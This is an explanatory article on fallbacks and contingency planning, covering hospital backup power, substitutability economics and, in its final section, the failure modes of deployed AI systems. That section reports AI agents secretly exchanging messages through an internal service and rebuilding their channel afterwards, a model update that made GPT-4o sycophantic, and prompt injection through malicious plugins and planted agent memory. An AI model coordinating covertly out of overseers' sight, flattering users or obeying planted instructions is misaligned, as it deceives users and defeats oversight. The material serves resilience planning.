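# Fallbacks, substitutes and contingency planning for failures of advanced technologies

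## What a fallback is and how a switch to one works

A fallback is an arrangement made in advance for continuing a service, perhaps at a lower level, when its usual means fails. Hospitals keep diesel generators for power cuts, and shops that normally take cards keep some cash in the till in case card payments fail. Most of the theory comes from two older fields, emergency planning and dependability engineering (the study of how far people can justifiably rely on a technical system). Fallbacks now matter for artificial intelligence too, because companies and public bodies have begun to run parts of their work on AI systems that others supply. If such a system fails or its supplier withdraws it, the harm depends partly on whether something else can do the work, how fast users can switch to it, and how long the replacement lasts.

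When a hospital loses mains power, batteries run the most sensitive equipment for the first few seconds, until a diesel generator starts. The generator supplies only selected circuits, for days if the fuel lasts, and anything not on those circuits stops working.

The generator is a *substitute* for the mains, meaning a different technology, supplier or method that can do the same job, though less well, more slowly or at a higher price. Not every substitute is a fallback. A hire company across town may own a generator large enough for the hospital, but a building needs the right connections before it can take power from outside, according to *Emergency Power Systems for Critical Facilities* (2014), a design guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. Until the hospital has those connections and an agreement with the hire company, that generator is a substitute but not a fallback.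 A *contingency plan* is the prepared set of triggers, decisions, roles and resources for a specified kind of failure. Here it would specify who calls the hire company and after how many hours.

### Four ways to deal with a failure

The hospital can try to prevent power failures. *Power Outages, Extreme Events and Health*, a review of research from 2011 and 2012, reports advice from the UK Department of Health that standby generators are only one part of a resilient supply. The department also advises hospitals to remove single points of failure from their wiring where they can, and to consider drawing on more than one regional supplier. A second supplier is a form of *redundancy*, which means having more than one way to perform a function.

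Substitution starts from the assumption that prevention will sometimes fail. Dependability engineers call the wider idea fault tolerance, which Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define as avoiding failures of service when faults are present. For computer systems, Swanson, Wohl and colleagues, in *Contingency Planning Guide for Information Technology Systems*, list three interim measures: moving to another site, using other equipment, and doing the work by hand. (The US standards institute NIST replaced that guide with a newer edition in 2010.)

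A substitute rarely does the whole job, so the hospital also needs a *degraded mode*, a reduced but defined level of service. On 28 April 2025 a blackout cut power across Spain and Portugal. *When the lights went out* (Goiana-da-Silva, Madureira-Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) describes how most Portuguese hospitals suspended planned operations, outpatient consultations and diagnostic tests to save energy, and gave priority to emergency departments and intensive care. Such cuts count as a degraded mode only if the hospital has listed in advance what it will stop; otherwise they are a partial failure.

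Recovery, finally, means repairing the cause and returning to normal operation. Spending on any one of the four does little for the others. Germany has done very well at prevention. Grid customers there lost an average of 13.3 minutes of power in 2018 and 12.0 in 2019, according to Breuer, Brettschneider and colleagues (2021) in *Erkenntnisse aus 31 Stunden Stromausfall in Berlin Köpenick*. But the outage they studied, in a district of Berlin in February 2019, lasted more than 31 hours.

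### From dependence to the return to normal

A switch to a fallback is one step in a sequence that can go wrong at any point: dependence on a technology, its failure, detection of the failure, the decision to switch, the switch itself, degraded operation, and the return to normal operation.

Avizienis and colleagues define one system's dependence on another as the extent to which the second system's dependability affects the first's. The less a user has done to tolerate a supplier's failures, they add, the more it trusts that supplier, and this trust may be "unthinking or unwilling". Contingency planning can fail here because people don't know what they depend on. Several Portuguese hospitals lost their water supply because the pumps were electric, and without purified water the affected units could not perform haemodialysis. The headquarters of the health service's executive board had no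 generator, and its chief executive had to move to the national ambulance institute to get a secure line.

A **failure** is the moment when a service departs from correct service, and an **outage** is the period until correct service resumes. An outage can involve wrong service as well as no service. For example, a failure occurred in Berlin at 14:10 on 19 February 2019, when construction work on a bridge severed a 110-kilovolt cable and cut off power to about 70,000 people and two hospitals.

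Loss of mains power is easy to detect, and engineers can give a machine an exact trigger for it. Under Brazilian rules summarised in *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units* (Marczyk, Saurin and colleagues, 2023), when voltage falls by 10% or more, emergency power must restart a mechanical ventilator automatically within 15 seconds and remain available for at least 24 hours. Other faults give no signal. Avizienis and colleagues call an error latent if it is present but undetected. Backup equipment is prone to latent errors because it stands idle, so a worn-out battery can go unnoticed until the mains fails. Goiana-da-Silva and colleagues suspect that poor maintenance made some medical devices run down early during the blackout, but they give no count. The hardest fault to detect is *silent degradation*, in which a system loses correctness but still responds on time and appears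 healthy.

**Decision.** Engineers decide in advance what happens in the first seconds and build an automatic switch to do it. After that, people must choose, often with poor information. Portuguese authorities learned 31 minutes into the blackout that it covered the whole peninsula and might last 24 hours. Their national coordination centre was fully active after about two hours. They finished listing the critical sites that needed generators and fuel after about five hours, and by then major hospitals were reporting dangerously low fuel. Hospitals also made decisions separately that caused problems for one another. Some units in central Portugal shut down their CT and MRI scanners to save power, so Coimbra's hospitals had to take in their stroke patients.

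The US National Electrical Code, as FEMA summarises it, allows 10 seconds to switch circuits essential for human life to backup power, and 60 seconds for a second group that includes heating and sewage disposal. Ten seconds is too long for some equipment, and The Joint Commission's *Emergency Power Systems* describes using a battery to bridge the gap. *How to Avoid Generator Failure in Hospitals*, by Fluegeman and Tan, lists three ways backup power can fail: the engine does not start, it starts but the switchgear does not connect it to the load, or it takes the load and then fails while running. After Hurricane Maria, a town in Puerto Rico had no hospital for six days because the hospital's generator had failed, the town's mayor told interviewers for *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease*.

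**Degraded operation.** A fallback that starts as planned may still fail later. One of the two Berlin hospitals reported unstable power 7 hours and 10 minutes after the cable broke, and its emergency supply collapsed completely 25 minutes later. The steps of switching then had to be repeated, with other hospitals as the fallback. Crews began moving 23 intensive and intermediate care patients, 18 of them on ventilators, 36 minutes after the collapse. Even if its generators keep running, a hospital gradually loses functions. Breuer and colleagues expect communications to fail within two hours. Between two and eight hours, they expect staff to lose access to patient data, the kitchen to stop and drinking water to run short, and after eight hours, medical care to suffer markedly. They assume that German hospitals can run on their own for up to 24 hours before fuel becomes the limit. Fuel deliveries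 depend on roads, and in Portugal failed traffic lights caused such bad jams that tankers needed police escorts.

Returning from a fallback takes work even after the main system is restored. Mains power came back fully in Köpenick after 31 hours and 20 minutes, but the patients were still in other hospitals and someone had to plan their return. Staff also have to enter paper notes into the electronic record and replace spoiled medicines. Goiana-da-Silva and colleagues expected the need to replace medicines to delay some treatment in the days after the Portuguese outage.

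Engineers write several of these links into their specifications. The US standard for backup power, NFPA 110, gives each installation a "Type", the maximum number of seconds before the backup takes over, and a "Class", the minimum number of hours the backup must run. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Hospital emergency power supply systems* describes a third rating, "Level", for the risk to human life if the installation fails.

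### Availability and what it hides

*Availability* is the share of time for which a service works:

availability = time working ÷ total time

A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with 99% availability is down for 87.6 hours a year, or more than three and a half days. Each additional nine divides the downtime by ten, giving 8.76 hours at 99.9% and about 53 minutes at 99.99%.

The German average of 13.3 minutes without power in a year is an availability of about 99.997%. For a customer in Köpenick who waited the full 31 hours and 20 minutes, availability in 2019 was at best 99.64%. Contingency plans are for the worst case, and an average over many customers is a poor guide to how bad that can be for one of them.

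Availability also doesn't measure how often a service stops. *Improving paediatric and neonatal care in rural district hospitals* reports voltage logs from five hospitals in Papua New Guinea. Over about six weeks, two of them had power 99% of the time, but one had 30 interruptions and the other had 119, so the second had to restart its equipment about four times as often. A patient on a ventilator needs uninterrupted power, and engineers measure that continuity separately as reliability.

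Suppose a hospital's mains power is available 99.9% of the time and a generator covers 90% of the hours when the mains are off. The mains are then off for 8.76 hours a year, and the hospital has no power for a tenth of that time, or about 53 minutes. This estimate holds only if the generator is no more likely to fail during a blackout than at other times. A *common-cause failure*, in which several supposedly separate systems fail for one shared reason, breaks that assumption. For example, floods during Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy submerged generators' fuel tanks and pumps, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *As Hurricane Matthew Threatens US Powered for Patients Highlights Important Steps*.

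A planner also cannot assume that the generator will work. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) warns that this assumption leads to gross errors, especially for long outages. NREL's *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators* estimates the chance that a generator is available when the outage begins, that it starts and takes the load, and that it keeps running. A single well-maintained generator had only an 80% chance of supplying power throughout a two-week outage. If the risk were the same every day, a 98.4% chance of getting through each day would compound to about 80% over the fourteen days.

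### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A *fail-safe* system stops harmlessly when it fails. Avizienis and colleagues formally define the term slightly more broadly, as a system whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, whether or not it halts. A *fail-operational* system must keep working after a fault because stopping would be dangerous. A scanner booked for a routine examination can fail safe, since the patient can come back next week. A ventilator has to be fail-operational, at least until someone can ventilate the patient by hand or move them.

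The difference depends on whether the system has a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without causing further harm. Whether one exists depends as much on how the machine is being used as on the machine itself. Switching off a CT scanner does not harm the scanner and does very little harm to a routine patient, but it deprives a stroke patient of an urgent diagnosis.

Buildings also differ in whether backup power must keep them running or only last until people can leave safely. Staff in a small outpatient clinic can stop treatment and lead everyone outside, so batteries that last from a few minutes to 90 minutes are enough, according to The Joint Commission. Building codes mostly aim to let people leave safely. FEMA cautions that the emergency power a code requires is often only enough for that, and does not keep a hospital's main functions going. A hospital can therefore comply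 with the rules for emergency power and still be unable to treat patients in a long blackout.

### The same terms for AI

An *AI model* is a program that has learned from data to turn an input, such as a question or an X-ray image, into an output, such as an answer or a suggested diagnosis. Its *provider* is the company that develops or supplies it. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own service. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on other software or equipment.

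A hospital that uses a provider's model to draft discharge letters is the deployer, and the chain from dependence to return applies to the letters as it does to the lights. Failures are harder to detect, though, because a model can keep producing fluent letters that are no longer accurate. The return may be a *rollback*, which restores an earlier version of the system. The question of a safe state also arises for an agent that books appointments and orders supplies, because stopping it halfway may leave an order placed without the matching appointment.

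### Written plans and rehearsed ones

*Going in Blind* (Hartman and Sokol, 2024) observes that hospitals generally rely on written policies for a loss of power. *Power Outage*, a simulation exercise for trainee anaesthetists, shows how much such a policy leaves out. The trainees must find another source of light for the surgeon, keep the patient breathing by other means, change from inhaled to intravenous anaesthetic, monitor vital signs without the usual screens, and agree with the rest of the team what to do with the patient. A policy could cover each of these tasks in a line, but doing them all at once in a dark room takes practice, and *Power Outage* cites evidence that anaesthesia staff get too little of it. The evidence that simulation helps is limited, since *Going in Blind* reports gains in confidence and leadership, which don't show that more patients survive.

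Portugal's hospitals had plans and activated them, but the plans made faulty assumptions about people and neighbours. Some staff rota software stopped working and telephones were unreliable, so staff arrived without clear instructions, and some departments had too many people while others had too few. A fallback needs named people who can reach the site and have done the task recently, because skills fade when a machine normally does the work. It also needs a time limit to test against, which organisations set by deciding how long an interruption they can tolerate.

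Equipment needs the same attention. In the generator study, reliability figures could differ by more than a factor of ten depending on maintenance, and NREL found that poorly maintained generators did not meet the needs of military bases in any arrangement. The Los Angeles County EMS Agency's *Los Angeles County Healthcare Facility Emergency Power Resilience Playbook* sorts hospitals by weaknesses that an inspector can find in advance. A hospital goes into the higher-risk tier if it has only one generator, has less than 48 hours of fuel, or relies on one or two generators, at least one of which is over 30 years old.

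Testing carries its own risk. Eric Cote, who wrote the playbook, was an expert witness in a lawsuit over a patient who died during emergency surgery at a hospital on the US west coast. By his account, the generator supplying the operating theatre failed while the hospital's engineers were testing it, and they had not checked with the surgical department that no operation was under way. The playbook now advises hospitals to warn clinical staff at least a day before each test, and to have an engineer confirm with the surgery department immediately beforehand.

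## How to tell whether a technology has a substitute

A fallback needs a substitute that can do the failed technology's job. Whether a technology has one is a matter of degree, and depends on the use, how much quality users can give up, and how much notice they have. A diesel generator can replace the mains in an intensive care unit for a few days, but it could not heat a city through the winter. A battery torch can replace only the ceiling lights, and does so poorly. With a year's notice, a hospital may be able to pay for a second grid connection, but with no notice it has only what is already on site.

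### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which firms change the ratio in which they use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If gas becomes 1% more expensive relative to electricity and firms cut their use of gas relative to electricity by 2%, the elasticity is 2. At an elasticity of zero, firms need the two inputs in fixed proportions, as a car factory needs one engine for each body.

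To calculate what a shortage does to output, economists often use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [a × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, X is the input at risk, Z is all the other inputs together, a is X's share of total costs in normal times, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. X, Z and Y are measured relative to their normal levels, so each equals 1 before anything goes wrong. When σ = 1, the exponent would require division by zero, so economists use the formula's limit, Y = X^a × Z^(1−a).

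Suppose X accounts for 10% of costs and 90% of X disappears, while the other inputs stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the inner exponents are −1, so the bracket is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 = 1.9. The outer exponent is also −1, so output is 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.53, a fall of 47%. With an elasticity of 2, the bracket is 0.1 × √0.1 + 0.9 = 0.932, and squaring it gives 0.868, a fall of 13%. The same formula gives the other entries below.

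| Loss of the input | Fall in output, elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| 90% | 13% | 21% | 47% |
| 100% | 19% | 100% | 100% |

The elasticity of substitution makes no visible difference when an economy loses 1% of an input. When it loses 90%, the damage can range from a bad year to the loss of almost half of output, depending on the elasticity. If the elasticity is 1 or lower, losing the whole input stops production, however small its share of costs.

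### Why cost share can mislead

The top row of the table illustrates a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small percentage change in one industry's productivity changes total output by that percentage multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry with sales worth 10% of GDP becomes 1% less productive, the economy loses about 0.1% of its output. The theorem is convenient because economists can apply it without knowing what the industry makes or what could replace it.

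The shortcut can be very inaccurate for large losses. Economists usually apply the theorem to logarithms. For a 90% loss, this gives a fall of 21%, the same as an elasticity of 1. If the true elasticity is 0.5, the damage is more than twice as large. The cost share is misleading because it was measured when X was plentiful. At an elasticity of 0.5, buyers bid up the price of the remaining X so much that its share of costs rises from 10% to 53%. At an elasticity of 2, they switch to other inputs, and X's share falls to about 3%.

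*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends Hulten's theorem to account for elasticities of substitution and links between industries, both of which the original ignores. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this correction almost triples the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. According to Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017), rapid rises in the price of oil came before almost all US recessions and seem to matter far more than the size of the oil sector would allow. The larger estimate would help explain this old puzzle.

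The tripling comes from a model, though, and a planner who wants to apply it to another technology needs an elasticity. Past data mostly record how buyers responded to ordinary price changes, which may be a poor guide to what they would do if nearly all the supply vanished overnight. The elasticity also depends on the time allowed. If petrol becomes scarce, drivers cannot replace their cars' engines that month, but they can buy a different kind of car within five years. Cost share is least informative for things that are free. Users of satellite timing signals pay nothing for them, so their cost share is zero however much an outage would cost.

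### Scoring substitutes for 62 metals

A single elasticity also hides differences between uses. In *On the materials basis of modern society*, Graedel, Harper and colleagues (2015) looked for substitutes for 62 metals and metalloids (elements, such as arsenic, that share some properties of metals), one use at a time. They listed the main uses of each in 2008, covering at least 80% of its tonnage, which typically took three to five uses. For each use, they searched the literature and interviewed materials scientists and product designers to find the best potential replacement, even if it was a bad one.

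They then rated the replacement's performance as exemplary, good, adequate or poor. These ratings count as 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means the metal is harder to replace. Uses that take more of the metal count more toward its score.

Half of all tungsten, for example, goes into cemented carbides, the hard materials in cutting and mining tools, where boron nitride is an adequate replacement. Another 32% goes into products such as filaments, electrodes, tool steels and turbine parts, where molybdenum or its alloys with nickel would perform well. The remaining 18% goes into assorted uses, including pigments and counterweights, which have no single substitute. Excluding these, the average score weighted by tonnage is about 53, near the middle of the scale. This average obscures the difference between a manufacturer of turbine parts, who has a good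 alternative, and a manufacturer of mining drills, who would have to accept a worse tool.

Graedel and colleagues found that none of the 62 metals had an exemplary substitute in all its major uses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the standard is very demanding and many users could accept a slightly worse product. A dozen metals are more worrying, because the potential substitutes for their major uses were inadequate or did not seem to exist. The problem also affects common metals. The study found no good substitutes for the major uses of copper, chromium, manganese or lead, though aluminium and zinc have moderate to good ones.

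Shortages can lead companies to develop substitutes, as many economists would expect, because scarcity raises prices and high prices make the search worthwhile. When a civil war in Zaire cut the supply of cobalt in the 1970s, scientists at General Motors and elsewhere developed magnets without it, and General Electric responded to a shortage of rhenium with turbine alloys that contain little or none. Both companies had to develop a new material rather than swap one metal for another. Graedel and colleagues quote a 2012 report for the European Parliament which found most substitutions still in research and development. They conclude that in many cases no suitable substitute is available at any price without seriously compromising the product.

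The researchers acknowledge that the scores are approximate, because they rest on expert judgement and on changing patterns of use. The scores also measure only performance, so a metal could score well even if losing it would leave factories idle for a year while engineers redesigned the product and suppliers built new plants.

### The lack of an alternative as a legal test

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, made governments decide which uses of those chemicals had no acceptable substitute. Industrialised countries had to phase out CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1 January 1996. According to a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) handbook, the treaty's members could still authorise production for uses they judged essential.

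The test in UNEP's *Decision IV/25* sets two conditions for the use of a chemical. The use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including cultural and intellectual life. There must also be no available alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and "acceptable from the standpoint of environment and health". Even then, a country may produce the chemical only if it has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and if existing or recycled stocks cannot meet the need.

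The procedure puts the burden on whoever wants the exemption. A government must nominate the use months before the members meet, and a technical panel then recommends how much of the chemical to allow and for how long. The panel must also set out steps to make alternatives available as soon as possible, and its later reports consider which uses should lose their essential status. The exemption therefore allows time to find a substitute. The contents of UNEP's handbook show that the members later adopted decisions to complete the move away from CFCs in pocket asthma inhalers and to promote an end to new nominations. Other uses lasted longer. UNEP's *Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties* lists an exemption for CFC-113 in Russian aerospace alongside nominations for 2014, eighteen years after the general deadline.

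Environmental and health effects matter because a substitute can do the job perfectly and carry the same hazard as the thing it replaces. HCFCs, chemicals that replaced CFCs in many uses, also damage the ozone layer, though less, and the Montreal Protocol now phases them out too. Shortages pose a similar problem. Graedel and colleagues found that the best substitute for a rare earth or a platinum-group metal is generally another metal from the same group, and its supply is exposed to the same risks. A planner therefore needs to know why the original might become unavailable before counting anything as its replacement.

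### Classes for AI systems

Nobody has published a study of AI systems on the scale of the metals research. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, offers a simpler scheme, written with British and European financial firms in mind. It uses the idea of an *impact tolerance*, which is the most disruption to a service that an organisation has decided can be borne, usually stated as a time. Shelby puts each AI system that a firm depends on into one of three classes:

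- **Substitutable:** the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- **Degradable:** the service could go back to a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or a program with fixed rules, within the impact tolerance.
- **Irreducible:** there is no workable fallback, and the service stops if the AI system does.

Shelby then derives four tiers by combining the class with *criticality*, meaning how much the AI system contributes to an important service and how badly its failure would disrupt that service.

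| Tier | Criticality | Class | Treatment in Shelby's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit, and work to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Maintain the fallback and rehearse it |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it, and watch for its spread into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

In one of Shelby's invented examples, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers' first questions and keeps a staffed contact centre that could handle all of them. The assistant is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. If the firm cuts the centre's staff below what the fallback requires, the assistant moves towards Tier 1, even though the AI has not changed. In another example, a firm replaces a rules-based program for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If it has dismantled the old program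 and has no equivalent, the model is in Tier 1 from the start.

A system's tier depends at least as much on the deployer as on the AI model. Two banks could use the same model for the same task but belong in different tiers because only one kept the old program running. An inventory of AI systems can therefore go out of date when a firm reorganises its staff, as well as when it buys new software.

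The scheme has no tier for a system that is degradable but not critical, although Tier 4 seems the natural place. The first two classes can also overlap, since a firm might be able to switch to another provider in six weeks and to manual work the same day. Each firm has to define "acceptable" effort and time for itself. Shelby calls the scheme qualitative and says that its thresholds are asserted, not calibrated. The worked examples are hypothetical, so there is no evidence yet that different assessors would put the same system in the same tier, or that firms that use the tiers cope better with a failure.

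The tiers also leave out how likely the loss is, which studies of metals usually assess separately. In its first study of critical minerals, the US National Research Council did not class copper as critical, despite its importance, because it judged the supply risk to be low. Shelby adopts the premise of the financial resilience rules that systems will fail, so likelihood plays no part in the ranking. This is sensible for ensuring that every critical service has a fallback, but less helpful to a firm that has ten systems in Tier 1 and only enough money to fix two.

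### How technologies become hard to replace

The firm that dismantled its old monitoring program made its dependence impossible to reduce. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the same process in whole societies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause. Now that the pollution is obvious, the change is difficult.

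A successful technology becomes hard to replace because other technologies grow up around it and come to depend on it, so replacing it means changing them as well. Collingridge called this *entrenchment*. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their economic and social lives, so knowledge of those effects tends to arrive along with entrenchment. Planners can also entrench a technology by preparing for its growth. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes this as what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to rise and build large central power stations to be safe. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, which makes the forecast appear to have been right.

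Collingridge thought attempts to predict a technology's consequences would fail, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. He considered a decision correctable if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little cost. This means keeping several technical options available and, when the cost of reversing a decision is unknown, preferring options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice is wrong. Collingridge looked for warning signs such as long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. A system of many small units leaves more options open than one with a few very large units, though Genus and Stirling note that it gives up economies of scale.

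Croy objects that correctability costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and that Collingridge's argument gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Mistakes are inevitable, but if they turn out to be rare or trivial, the money would be wasted. And when a goal is urgent, such as finding a treatment for AIDS, it can be reasonable to choose a faster route that is harder to reverse.

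In the CES example, suppose that keeping an alternative available would raise the elasticity of substitution from 0.5 to 2. In a year when 90% of the input disappears, output would then fall by 13% instead of 47%, saving 34% of normal output. If such a year comes once a century, the alternative is worth at most about 0.34% of output a year to someone who is neutral about risk. If it comes once a decade, the figure is 3.4%. Anyone who pays more than that loses on average, and the price should include the gains forgone by keeping people and equipment on an older method. Early in a technology's life, there is little basis for choosing between the two frequencies, which is Croy's point.

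Croy's advice is more modest than Collingridge's. He says that at least some of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct. He also points out that ignorance comes in degrees, and that people in 1990 could predict the effects of an electric car far better than people in 1908 could predict those of the first cars. A bank that is about to dismantle its rules-based monitoring program is closer to the 1990 case. It knows what the program does and what it costs to maintain, and it can test how many suspicious payments the program would miss. It still has to estimate how often, and in what way, the AI model will fail.

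## The ways deployed AI systems fail

A bank that uses an AI model to monitor payments has to prepare for the model to make mistakes as well as to stop working. The model could pass payments that it should flag, behave differently after an update, or follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in an invoice. If it can also freeze accounts, it might freeze the wrong ones. A team that can check payments by hand would cover an outage, but it would not help with mistakes that go unnoticed, because nobody would know to call the team in.

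### What a fallback has to cope with

When planning a fallback, five features of a failure matter more than its technical cause. The switch to the fallback cannot begin until the failure is noticed, and a fast failure does more harm before then. A failure that affects more users at once needs a larger fallback. For example, a contact centre can take over from an AI assistant more easily for one branch's customers than for the whole bank's. If the failure cannot be undone, a fallback can only stop the damage from growing, and someone still has to repair the damage already done. A fallback with the same fault is no use, because it would fail in the same way.

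| Kind of failure | When people notice | How fast it spreads | Who is affected at once | Can it be undone? | When the fallback shares the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of service | Within minutes | Instantly | Everyone on the service | Mostly, once service returns | It runs on the same infrastructure |
| Silent degradation | After days or weeks, if ever | Slowly or in jumps | Often a changing fraction of users | Only by finding and redoing the affected work | It uses the same model or servers |
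| Harmful update | Within days | As fast as the release | Everyone on the new version | The model can go back, but its past answers remain | It takes the same update |
| Manipulated input | Often late | To each system that reads the input | Anyone whose system reads it | Only after someone removes the planted material | It reads the same material |
| Agent beyond its authority | Often late | At machine speed | Outsiders as well as users | Often not | It has similar training and permissions |

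The entries describe typical cases, and the kinds of failure overlap. For example, an update can silently degrade a model, and manipulated input can make an agent exceed its authority.

### Loss of service

On 4 July 2026, heavy use by OpenAI's AI agents brought down an internal service from which they downloaded software packages, and the company had rebuilt it by 8 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Only research work inside one company depended on that service. When a provider's public service goes down, every deployer can lose it at once, and several providers can fail together. A provider can also end service deliberately, for instance when a government orders it to withdraw a model.

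An obvious failure can draw attention away from a hidden one. OpenAI opened a security incident the day after the outage began. For weeks, agents had been using the package service to exchange messages without authorisation. The rebuild restored the service and happened to delete the messages. The leaders of the response did not know how significant the messages were, and OpenAI resumed its tests. The underlying problem remained, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

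### Silent degradation

Engineers who run large computer networks call it a *grey failure* when a component is neither fully working nor fully broken. Shelby argues that AI makes grey failure normal, and gives the example of a lender that starts lending to a new group of customers. Its credit-scoring model still scores every application on time, but the scores get less and less accurate for the new group. Because the model never goes down, the lender never breaches an impact tolerance stated as hours of downtime.

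Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a spell of poor answers from Claude models in August and September 2025 to three faults in the infrastructure that runs them. The longest began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming feature that let the model take in much longer documents. At first this affected 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse, and at the peak, during one hour on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

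A fault that affects a small share of requests can still reach many users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message misrouted. If each request had an independent 0.8% risk, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of encountering the fault. In practice, a user's later requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had long runs of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

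The other two faults began in late August. One made the models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code, and Anthropic rolled back the change that caused it on 2 September. The other affected how the models chose words. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is and picks from the likely ones, but a shortcut for finding the likeliest words sometimes returned completely wrong results. Engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024, not knowing that the workaround also hid this one. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause.

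Anthropic's tests did not pick up the decline that users were reporting, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Symptoms differed between platforms, and the fault in how the models picked words could make the same prompt work once and fail the next time. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal feedback until late in the month.

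A deployer would also have struggled to detect the fault with its own checks. Suppose a company regularly tests the model on questions with known answers, the model normally gets 5% of them wrong, and every misrouted request produces a wrong answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the error rate rises to just under 5.8%. The company would need about 3,300 questions before the extra errors were twice as large as ordinary chance variation. In the worst hour, 100 questions would have been more than enough, because the model would have made about 20 errors instead of 5. Small, frequent tests therefore catch severe faults well, but they can miss mild ones for weeks.

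Amazon and Google also run Claude for their customers, and either service would have been a good fallback. By Anthropic's own figures, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults affected neither service. But switching services would not have helped if the fault had been in the model itself, and no fallback could correct the answers that people had already used.

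### A harmful update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. After the update, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

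OpenAI still had the previous version, so it could restore it. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the new model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The new prompt was a stopgap until the rollback finished, much as a hospital's battery supplies power until the generator starts. The episode lasted about five days from the start of the release to the end of the rollback, and the rollback could not withdraw advice that the model had already given.

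The update had passed OpenAI's checks. It was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating. Users sometimes prefer to be agreed with, so the preference that made the model more flattering probably also improved the trial results. In effect, the training and the test had a common-cause failure. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results. A deployer that uses customer satisfaction to decide when to switch to a fallback would have the same weakness.

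### Manipulated input

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. Anyone who can plant text in an email, a web page or the description of a software tool can therefore try to give the model orders, which is called *prompt injection*. Plugins for AI agents are one route, because they can contain plain-language instructions as well as conventional malware. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, contained 336 malicious plugins, including password stealers disguised as trading bots. It gives no figure for victims.

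Rolling back to an earlier version of a model, or switching to a different model, may not undo the damage. Many agents keep a memory between sessions, and Microsoft's security testers often managed to plant instructions in it. A single success was enough for the agent to carry the instructions into later sessions. The replacement model would still read the same memory unless someone cleaned it.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a hypothetical failure in an electricity grid. An attacker alters a document that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a rushed employee, tired of alerts, accepts it. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which delays containment. The employee was supposed to be the safeguard but had no independent way to check the recommendation. A person is a much better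 fallback when they have a source of information that the AI does not use, such as a direct reading from the equipment.

### An agent beyond its authority

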